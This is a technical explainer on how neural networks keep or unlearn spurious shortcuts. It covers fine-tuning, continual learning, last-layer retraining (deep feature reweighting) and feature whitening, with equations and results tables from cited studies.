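Fine-tuning usually takes small steps to keep useful features from the first round of training, but small steps can also preserve a shortcut. In *continual learning*, where one network learns a series of tasks, *stability* is how well the network keeps what it has learned, and *plasticity* is how readily it changes. To unlearn a shortcut, a network needs stability for its core features and plasticity for the spurious one, but most training methods set the same balance for both kinds of feature.

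The two-weight classifier shows the cost of too much stability. It started the second round with a core weight of 0.4 and a spurious weight of 0.6, and group-balanced data moved these to 1 and 0. Suppose the loss now includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance that the weights have moved. Training then ends at

$$w_c = \frac{1 + 0.4\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.6\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

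With λ = 1, the weights move only halfway, to 0.7 and 0.3. If λ is above 5, the classifier still gets waterbirds on land wrong, even though the data are balanced and training has converged. Small steps have a similar effect if training is short. With steps a tenth of the earlier size, 50 steps on balanced data leave the spurious weight at 0.36 instead of almost zero.

### Four tests for a shortcut

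Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut that has survived fine-tuning. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a small box, three pixels wide, to some of the photographs. The position of the box depended on the class, so the network could work out the label from the box alone. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 photographs without boxes and tested it on four versions of the test images:

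- **No cue:** the photograph has no box.
- **Cue:** the box is in the position that matches the class.
- **Random cue:** the box is in a random position.
- **Random image:** the box stays in place, but a different photograph replaces the original. The correct answer is still the class that matches the box.

A network that ignores the box should score about the same on the first three tests and about 10% on the last, which is chance with ten classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for two learning rates (step sizes) and for *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, a method Lubana and colleagues designed to remove the shortcut.

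| First-round images with a box | Second round | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| 90% | small steps | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | medium steps | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

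On photographs without boxes, the network fine-tuned with small steps did slightly better than the one Lubana and colleagues repaired (75.8% against 74.1%). It had learned to recognise the objects, but when the box and the object indicated different classes, it still relied on the shortcut and nearly always predicted the class the box indicated.

Medium steps weakened the shortcut much more when 90% of the first-round images had a box than when 60% did. When every image had a box, even small steps changed what the network relied on. Lubana and colleagues explain that this network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so it had to change to fit the new data. A network trained with boxes on only some images already does fairly well on images without them, so it has less error to learn from. This may also be why the bias in the yellow-square experiment didn't grow steadily with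 the number of marked dogs.

### A straight line between two networks

Lubana and colleagues connect these results to the shape of the loss. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained networks, the straight line between them is

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At t = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The networks have *linear mode connectivity* on a dataset if mixing them in this way never gives a higher loss than the same mixture of their two losses:

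$$L(\gamma(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the loss rises above this level anywhere along the line, there is a *barrier* between the networks. Reordering a network's internal units changes the order of its weights but not its outputs, so the researchers also checked whether matching the two networks' units removed any barrier.

Even after this matching, they found barriers on the straight lines between networks that used the box and networks that ignored it, though some curved paths had no barriers. They conjecture that if every such straight line between two networks has a barrier, the networks must rely on different features, and they show that this holds in a simplified model with one hidden layer.

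Two classifiers can use different features even when there is no barrier between them. If the background always matches the bird, a two-weight classifier that uses only the bird (weights 1 and 0) and one that uses only the background (0 and 1) both give the right answer, and so does every mixture of their weights. A barrier after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that the network has changed which features it relies on, but the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that it hasn't.

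In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the learning rate determined whether a barrier appeared. After 100 epochs on images without boxes, networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates remained connected to the original and responded to the box much as the original did. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box.

The two-weight classifier can't reproduce this result, because the weight on an absent feature has zero gradient, whatever the step size. In a deep network, the same weights help process both the box and the photograph, so a large change made for the photographs probably also disrupts the response to the box. Large changes can also disrupt useful features. Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps may distort the first-round features so much that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch.

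### Fine-tuning across a barrier

Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to change the network's features without this damage. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(D_{\text{NC}};\theta) + L_B + \tfrac{1}{K}\,L_I .$$

The first is the ordinary log loss on D_NC, the images without the cue. The second creates a barrier between the current weights θ and the first-round weights θ_C:

$$L_B = \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\,1 - L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(D_C;\,(1-t)\,\theta + t\,\theta_C\bigr)\bigr| .$$

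At each step, the method picks a random point on the line between the two sets of weights and pushes the loss there, measured on the original data D_C, towards 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 37%, so the networks along the line have to perform badly. Without a target value, training could increase this loss without limit.

A barrier makes the new network different from the old one but doesn't determine which features it uses. The third term does this by comparing average feature vectors z̄ for each of the K classes:

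$$L_I = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|\,\bar z_k(D_C) - \bar z_k(D_{\text{NC}})\,\bigr\|^2 .$$

It penalises the network if the average for a class differs between the original data and the data without the cue. Lubana and colleagues found that they needed both added terms.

The method removed nearly all reliance on the box in CIFAR-10, but it was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together identified the class. When 90% of the first-round images had a box, the repaired network scored 28.5% on images without the box and 72.9% on images with it. On random images, where chance is 1%, it scored 46.0%, compared with 30.9% for fine-tuning with small steps, so here the repaired network followed the box more often.

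The second dataset in all these experiments lacked the cue instead of balancing it, so it contained no direct evidence against relying on the box. The results don't show that small steps would fail on group-balanced data. The same limit applies to the comparison with last-layer retraining, which usually uses balanced data. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also needs the original data and a second dataset known to lack the cue. Such a dataset could be hard to find for a feature like the background, which every photograph has.

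The boxes were also synthetic, and a box in a fixed position is much easier to detect than most natural shortcuts. But Lubana and colleagues cite some support from real text. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that language classifiers separated by a barrier relied on different attributes of the input.

### Large steps on biased data

Large learning rates can also weaken a shortcut while the training data still contain it. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network on data in which between 2.5% and 10% of the examples contradicted a shortcut. Higher rates improved accuracy on test data without the correlation, as well as worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. If the rate is too high, however, training diverges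 or accuracy collapses.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to the examples where the shortcut fails. Once a network has learned the shortcut, large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on these examples. The losses on these examples then dominate the gradient, which has the same effect as giving them more weight.

The background-only rule on Waterbirds shows how strong this effect could be. The pushes towards and away from the background balance at odds of 19 to 1. If large steps double the network's raw output, the odds become 361 to 1. The minority images then supply 99% of the loss instead of three quarters, and the push away from the background is 19 times as strong as the push towards it.

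This can't explain why large steps removed the box in Lubana and colleagues' experiment, because their second dataset contained no exceptions. It may also matter less on group-balanced data, where half of the examples contradict the shortcut and a network that relies on it makes many errors at any learning rate. A larger rate could still help there by moving the weights further in the same number of steps.

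Training could also move some layers more than others. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that no single layer of a vision network causes a shortcut. Earlier layers typically did more to encode the spurious feature, while later layers lost more of the core feature. This balance varied across datasets and architectures, so learning rates or frozen layers that work for one combination may fail for another.

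### Bias that moves between tasks

A network in use may go through many rounds of training, and bias can then spread in two directions. *Forward transfer*, the kind described so far, carries bias from an earlier task to a later one. In *backward transfer*, a shortcut in new data changes the network's answers on a task it learned before. Lee and colleagues studied both by making one task in a sequence biased and measuring the effect on the others.

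The study compared plain fine-tuning with methods that protect old knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the network's outputs. Experience replay stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. PackNet freezes the weights that earlier tasks use. Most of these methods have a setting that makes the network more stable or more plastic.

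Forward transfer grew as the network became more stable, but it was small under plain fine-tuning. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a revised version of the study, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) report that adding or removing colour changed 11.53% of the correct answers on an unbiased second task when the first task was biased, and 10.72% when it was unbiased.

In Lee and colleagues' CelebA experiment, plain fine-tuning left no visible trace of the gender bias, and they infer that some kinds of bias are easier to forget than others. Salman and colleagues' network kept the same bias, but the length of training could also explain the difference. The settings in the 2024 version of Lee and colleagues' paper imply about 3,900 steps on 10,000 faces for each task, roughly twenty times as many as Salman and colleagues used on a dataset of the same size. If the 2023 experiment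 used similar settings, its weights had much more time to move.

Backward transfer, by contrast, was strongest under plain fine-tuning and weakened as the network became more stable. PackNet avoids it because training on the new task can't change the weights that the old task uses. A method that protects an unbiased network from new bias will therefore also preserve any bias the network already has.

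Biases can also add up. Lee and colleagues trained a network on five tasks in sequence, varying the number of biased tasks among the first four from none to all. The more biased tasks the network had learned, the more colour affected its answers on the unbiased fifth task, especially when the network was stable. In another sequence, the first task linked age to gender and the second linked it to smiling, and both biases mostly appeared in the third. A biased first task did more harm when the second was mildly biased, perhaps because a shortcut is easier to learn a second time.

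### Repairing the last layer from memory

Lee and colleagues propose a repair that works with any of these methods. As each task arrives, they store examples in a small memory, keeping the numbers from each combination of task, class and group as equal as possible. After the final task, they retrain only the last layer on this memory. The table shows results from the 2024 version. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, bias is the share of correct answers that change when colour or image noise is added or removed. For CelebA, it is the average difference in accuracy between men and women with the same label.

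| Data | Method before the repair | Images in memory | Accuracy before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | plain fine-tuning | 2,000 | 20.5% → 30.2% | 52.9% → 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LwF | 2,000 | 67.8% → 70.8% | 28.3% → 18.0% |
| CelebA | LwF | 320 | 95.5% → 94.2% | 29.4% → 23.1% |
| CelebA | EWC | 160 | 95.0% → 88.5% | 28.4% → 16.0% |
| ImageNet | iCaRL | 2,000 | 36.8% → 41.8% | 34.6% → 12.9% |

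The repair reduced bias in every case but never removed it. Lee and colleagues note that the features passed to the last layer may still be biased. The largest reduction in the table was for iCaRL, a replay method for which they retrained all layers, not just the last. This fits the idea that the earlier weights also have to move, but iCaRL also classifies images differently, which could explain some of the reduction.

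Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, tested the repair under harder conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on eight CelebA tasks in turn, each with a 95% match between the label and gender. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 14.9% with plain fine-tuning and 21.8% with DER++, a standard replay method. The balanced-memory repair reached 55.7%, and their own method, which selects memory examples by their loss and needs no group labels, reached 58.8%. These are large gains, but random guessing would score 50% because each task has only two classes.

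Standard replay did so badly partly because it fills its memory at random. Storing old data preserves the old bias unless the memory includes enough images that contradict the shortcut. The memory held 1,024 images, or about 128 per task by the end, and only about six of those 128 would contradict the shortcut. When Capitani and colleagues filled the memory at random in their own method, worst-group accuracy fell from 57.0% to 17.9%.

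### Shortcuts that change from task to task

Different biases might cancel out if a network sees enough tasks. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022), an early study of this case, trained networks to separate means of transport, including horses, from other animals in CIFAR-10. Each task marked the images with a square of a different colour. Each colour could predict the label in its own task but not across all the tasks together.

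Lee and colleagues tested whether two opposite biases cancel. In the first CelebA task, men were mostly old and women mostly young, and the second task reversed this. When the faces were otherwise similar in both tasks, replaying all the old data reduced the accuracy gap between men and women to about 3 points. But when the first task contained only faces with closed mouths and the second only faces with slightly open ones, the gaps were 63 and 44 points. The network had apparently learned one shortcut for closed mouths and the opposite one for open mouths. The combined data were balanced for age and gender overall, but not among faces with the same mouth position.

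The order of training can matter even when the final dataset is the same. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) created images of simple objects, to be classified by whether they contained both a sphere and a small cube. Each of three tasks also had a perfect shortcut: a blue object in the first, a metal one in the second and a large one in the third. In the stricter version, a shortcut from one task could give the wrong answer in another.

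A ResNet-18 trained on all three tasks at once reached 95.7% on new images without shortcuts. When it learned the tasks in turn, it reached only 72.6% even though it kept all the earlier data, so its earlier training still affected the result. The balanced-memory repair scored 49.5%, no better than chance. It used only 100 stored images, and no task contained exceptions to its own shortcut.

The sequential network also scored lower on the three tasks themselves, at 86% to 91% compared with 98% to 99% for joint training, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. A second type of model, which first identifies the objects and then applies a rule, scored 69.9% when trained in sequence and 70.8% when trained jointly, so the large effect of training order may be specific to the ResNet.

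### Updating a repaired network

Backward transfer is a close parallel to updating a repaired network on biased data, though these experiments did not test that case. The repaired network corresponds to one that has learned an unbiased first task, and the update corresponds to training on a biased second task. If the comparison holds, plain fine-tuning on data like the original training set would gradually undo the repair.

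In the two-weight example, how far the weights move depends on how well the core feature works. A classifier with a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0 makes no errors when every bird is clearly visible, so even biased data wouldn't change it. Suppose instead that half of the birds are half hidden. A long second round of training on group-balanced data then gives a core weight of 1.2 and a spurious weight of 0. Updating this classifier on data in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time moves the weights to 0.84 and 0.33. The output for a half-hidden waterbird on land falls from 0.60 to 0.09, which is still correct, but hiding slightly more of the bird could make it wrong.

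In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) tested how networks respond when a shortcut first appears in the second task. The first task used CIFAR-100 images without an artificial cue. The second introduced four new classes, two of which had a magenta patch in every image. Covering the patch raised accuracy on those two classes from 60.1% to 67.6% for a network trained with DER++, but lowered it from 62.8% to 60.8% for one trained only on the new classes. This could mean that earlier training protects a network from adopting a new shortcut, but it is unclear why the patch would reduce accuracy on classes it always accompanied in training. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether the networks with earlier training did better or worse overall. Gu and Shi caution that results may vary with the network and dataset.

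The evidence on backward transfer suggests letting the weights move freely during the repair and restricting them during later updates. Replay can help during those updates if its memory is group-balanced, but a random sample of the original data would bring back the old imbalance. New data can also become less balanced unintentionally, for example when members of a poorly served group stop using the system. The group-by-group tests and background swaps used to check the repair need repeating after each update, because average accuracy could miss the damage, as it would have missed the box in Lubana and colleagues' network.

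## Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining freezes every layer of a network except the final linear one, which it replaces with a new layer fitted to held-out data, meaning data that the first round of training did not use. The frozen layers can't improve, so the method works only if they already produce the core features in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that they usually do, and that ERM learns the core features but gives them too little weight in the final layer.

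### Core features that the network underuses

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each version with ERM, then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
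|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any misleading backgrounds. It failed on most images in its worst group, but when the background was removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's raw output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-weight classifier also adds the contributions of bird and background, so it is a reasonable simplified model of the last layer on this dataset.

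The effect also appeared when the task was to recognise the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

A harder test used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten zero or one above a picture that determined the label. A ResNet-20 without pretraining scored 0% on the worst group when the top digit matched the label in every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues then used group-balanced data to fit a new linear classifier to its frozen features. This classifier did well when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of picture.

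Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control experiment that limits what can be concluded from the result for perfect shortcuts. They trained a network only on the top digits and then fitted a last layer to the full images. It reached 92.5% when the lower pictures were digits, 92.1% when they were clothing, and 61.4% when they were cars and trucks. For clothing and vehicles, the network trained on full images with a perfect shortcut did about as well as this control. Some of what a new last layer recovers may therefore come from general-purpose features that would help with almost any picture.

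Pretraining raises a similar doubt about Waterbirds. With ImageNet features and no first round of training on Waterbirds, a new last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. With a first round but no pretraining, it reached only 53.9%. Most of the useful bird features therefore seem to come from ImageNet. CelebA is better evidence that models learn core features from biased training, since worst-group accuracy there was 73.1% with pretraining alone and 85.0% with the first round alone.

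### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

The procedure that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), is last-layer retraining on group-balanced data:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels, usually the validation set. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
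3. Run these examples through the frozen network and store the feature vector z that reaches the last layer. In a ResNet-50, it has 2,048 entries. Rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, and m examples in the balanced subset, step 4 solves

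$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\bigr)+\lambda\sum_k |w_k| .$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced subsets are small. The Waterbirds subset has about 500 images for fitting 2,048 weights. The CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men, so a balanced subset has 728 faces. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set and measured worst-group accuracy on the other half.

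The table compares the results with ERM and with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which trains the whole network to minimise the highest loss among the known groups. Averages are in brackets, and the CivilComments results use the sixteen finer groups.

| Benchmark | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
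| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. It needs group labels only for the validation set, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set. Most competing methods already use validation group labels to choose their settings, so DFR often needs no additional labels, though it uses those labels more directly.

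Kirichenko and colleagues also tried retraining more layers on the balanced validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.1% for the last layer alone, 90.7% for the last block of layers and 35.6% for the whole network. On CelebA, it was 88.3%, 83.0% and 77.8%. This comparison puts full fine-tuning at a disadvantage because every retrained layer started from random weights, so the whole network had to learn visual features from a few hundred images. When they fine-tuned a whole network pretrained on ImageNet on the same balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Neither experiment tested whether continuing to train all layers from the first-round weights would work better than retraining only the last layer.

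### Whether group DRO learns better features

If ERM and group DRO learn equally good features, the advantage of group DRO must lie in its last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared the features by training networks with each method and then retraining the last layer of each with DFR. On Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90.0%.

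The results were similar on the other datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look little like ImageNet images. The X-rays had no group labels for training, so the comparison there was with a method that reweights classes. After DFR, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points. The researchers had tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy but not ERM, so the comparison did not favour ERM.

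This is good evidence that group DRO mainly changes how the last layer weighs features, but the two networks' features may still differ. DFR measures how well a linear layer can decode the core feature, which can be easy even when the network also encodes a strong spurious feature.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered more than the choice of robust training method. DFR retrains only the last layer, on balanced data, so it can't supply knowledge that the frozen layers lack. Izmailov and colleagues found a linear relation between a network's ordinary test accuracy and its worst-group accuracy after DFR. Strong regularisation did little to improve the features on most benchmarks. With ConvNeXt, a newer network than ResNet-50, plain ERM followed by DFR reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On the satellite photographs, where the groups are world regions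 and there are 62 classes, the same method reached 50%, which was then the best published result.

### Why held-out examples work better

DFR also improves on ERM when it balances the original training set, but usually by less. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three versions. The last version excludes the minority groups from the first round of training and uses their training examples only for the new layer.

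| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Balanced training data, minorities new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

The amount of data can't explain the CelebA result. The training set contains over seven times as many blond men as the validation set, yet retraining the last layer with them gave a score almost eight points lower than retraining with validation data. When the first round of training left those men out, the score after retraining with them rose above the one for validation data, even though the first-round network had classified only 21.7% of its worst group correctly.

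Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the features. A network may produce different feature vectors for minority images it has trained on than for new images from the same group. The researchers saw such a shift when they plotted the features for Waterbirds.

A small example shows how memorisation could mislead the new layer. Suppose this layer receives a bird feature of strength 0.5, a background feature of strength 1, and a memory feature of strength 1. The memory feature always points to the correct label, but only for minority images from the first round. It is zero for all other images. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 are:

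| Balanced data | Bird weight | Background weight | Memory weight | Margin on a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round images | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Held-out images | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The groups are balanced in both rows. In the first row, the memory feature corrects the errors that the background causes, so the last layer keeps part of the shortcut. On a new image, the memory feature doesn't help and the margin nearly disappears.

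### The dispute over imbalanced held-out data

New examples may help even when they are not balanced by group. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported that holding back part of the training set and retraining the last layer on it could substantially improve worst-group accuracy. They also found that balancing only the classes was already a strong baseline. They left open why retraining on held-out data worked. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, investigated that question in a December 2025 paper that largely overturned the earlier interpretation.

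Hill and colleagues began with a hypothesis based on *neural collapse*, in which the feature vectors of each class converge towards the class mean late in training. They expected the original last layer to suit majority examples best, because those examples dominate the mean. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new layer trained on them could find a better boundary. Gradient descent would then push that boundary towards the *maximum-margin* solution, which leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. Earlier theory connects this solution to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

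To look for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes, Σ_W, with the spread between the class means, Σ_B:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where K is the number of classes and † marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. The exact calculation needs at least 144 GiB of memory, so they estimated it from a few random vectors, which takes under 4 MiB. NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

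This rules out a general collapse, but not the feature shift that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in minority groups. NC₁ averages over all training examples, so 56 memorised waterbirds on land would hardly affect it.

The results also did not support the maximum-margin half of the hypothesis. A group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the new layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin solution.

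Hill and colleagues then varied the *group ratio*, which is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples in each class. They tested ratios from 0.05 to 1.0 in both rounds, keeping the classes equal and the amount of data in each round constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM network on the data reserved for the other network's second round.

Last-layer retraining brought clear gains only when the second dataset had a higher group ratio than the first, and worst-group accuracy fell when the second dataset was less balanced. The final score was close to that of a network trained with ERM at the second dataset's ratio, especially on CivilComments. Tests with a different type of network, a Swin Transformer, gave matching results on the two image benchmarks.

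Hill and colleagues also report the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and last-layer retraining, averaged over the group ratios. It was 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where it was only 0.35 for one of the ratios. Each coefficient covers just five group ratios, and a correlation does not show which score is higher, so the direct comparison of scores at different ratios is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

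They also tested the benchmarks in their original proportions, without class balancing. Retraining the last layer on equally imbalanced data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on all four datasets.

They trace the gains reported in 2023 to how the experiments were set up. For Waterbirds, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had used half of the standard validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. For CelebA and CivilComments, the first round of training had sampled small classes more often. This can damage worst-group accuracy over a long run, so there was more for retraining to repair. Automatic feature reweighting also makes the groups more balanced in effect, by giving extra weight to held-out examples that the first-round network handles badly.

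This account does not explain why last-layer retraining beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation in three combinations of class-balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter in such cases.

### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the group ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best mix for this dataset had more majority than minority examples. Plain ERM with the original proportions did better on MultiNLI than any version of last-layer retraining they tried.

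Balancing the groups can still help. Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost nine points on MultiNLI with fully balanced data. The original data contain about 44 times as many entailment examples without a negation word as with one. Equal groups can improve on that ratio without being the best choice.

A likely reason is that negation in MultiNLI is partly a core feature, since a classifier that ignored it would get some pairs wrong. In one pair, the first sentence describes a clash about art and the second says there is no clash. Without the word "no", the second sentence would follow from the first instead of contradicting it. In Waterbirds, the background plays no part in determining the correct label.

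### Spurious signals in the frozen features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions. The balanced second dataset had 240 images, 60 from each group.

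| Group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions but produced more false alarms for benign lesions without a patch. The table is weak evidence about the patch itself, though. If the first-round network had treated pasted patches as a sign of a benign lesion, they should have lowered its accuracy on malignant images, and they did not. Its low accuracy on malignant lesions probably has more to do with class imbalance, as the training set had 1,914 malignant and 14,445 benign images. After DFR, the network classified malignant images more accurately with a pasted patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to recognise traces of the pasting, which occurred only in malignant images.

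Le and colleagues base their objection on heat maps of individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up the feature vector. DFR set the weights of 96% of them to zero, including neurons that responded mainly to patches or image edges. Some of the neurons it kept responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Heat maps for whole images also still somewhat emphasized the patch, although less than the lesion.

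A last layer can keep a mixed neuron and still give an answer that doesn't depend on the patch. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.4x_c + 0.6x_s and another outputs x_s alone. Subtracting 0.6 times the second from the first leaves 0.4x_c, without the spurious feature. However, subtraction can't correct a neuron that stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch appears, and a penalty that removes most neurons makes useful corrections less likely. Le and colleagues caution that heat maps may be inaccurate and that results on one collection of skin images may not hold elsewhere. Pasting patches onto new images and counting how many diagnoses change would be a more direct test, if the pasting left no traces.

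### Whitening the features first

Part of the remaining reliance may come from how the last layer is fitted. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a penalty on squared weights favours features with large variance. They write λ_k for the variance of the feature vectors along their k-th principal direction, and v_k for the influence of that direction on the output, measured per standard deviation. The penalty then becomes

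$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the penalty for using the background is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for using the bird with the same influence. Training without a penalty similarly favours the background when the classes are separable, because the maximum-margin solution also minimises ‖w‖². This fits Bombari and Mondelli's definition of a simple feature as one with large variance.

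*Whitening* removes the preference without needing group labels. It rotates the feature vectors onto their principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. Ordinary standardisation, as in step 3 of DFR, also needs no group labels, but it rescales each entry separately, which leaves the correlations between entries in place.

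Holstege and colleagues worked out what whitening achieves in a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise values than training examples. If ρ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, and both features have noise variance σ², their influences on the output tend to

$$\text{core}=\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},\qquad \text{spurious}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

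Whitening removes any advantage the spurious feature gains from its original scale, but the feature still has influence if it improves the average prediction. When the attribute matches the label in 90% of examples (ρ = 0.8) and there is little noise (σ² = 0.01), the core feature has an influence of 0.97 and the spurious feature has an influence of 0.02. With more noise (σ² = 1), the influences are 0.40 and 0.24.

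On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced last layer by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening helps only if the high-variance features are the spurious ones. They suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not be high-variance and may be needed for the task.

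Adding whitening to DFR significantly improved worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds validation set in this experiment kept the training set's correlation and included just 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset had 52 images. Whitening may be most useful when balanced data are this scarce. The standard validation set provides about 500 balanced images, and it is uncertain how much whitening would add to DFR with that many.

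Whitening also inflates noise when the number of examples is close to the number of features, because it divides by the measured variance, which is almost zero in some directions. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

### Why frozen features sometimes keep a bias

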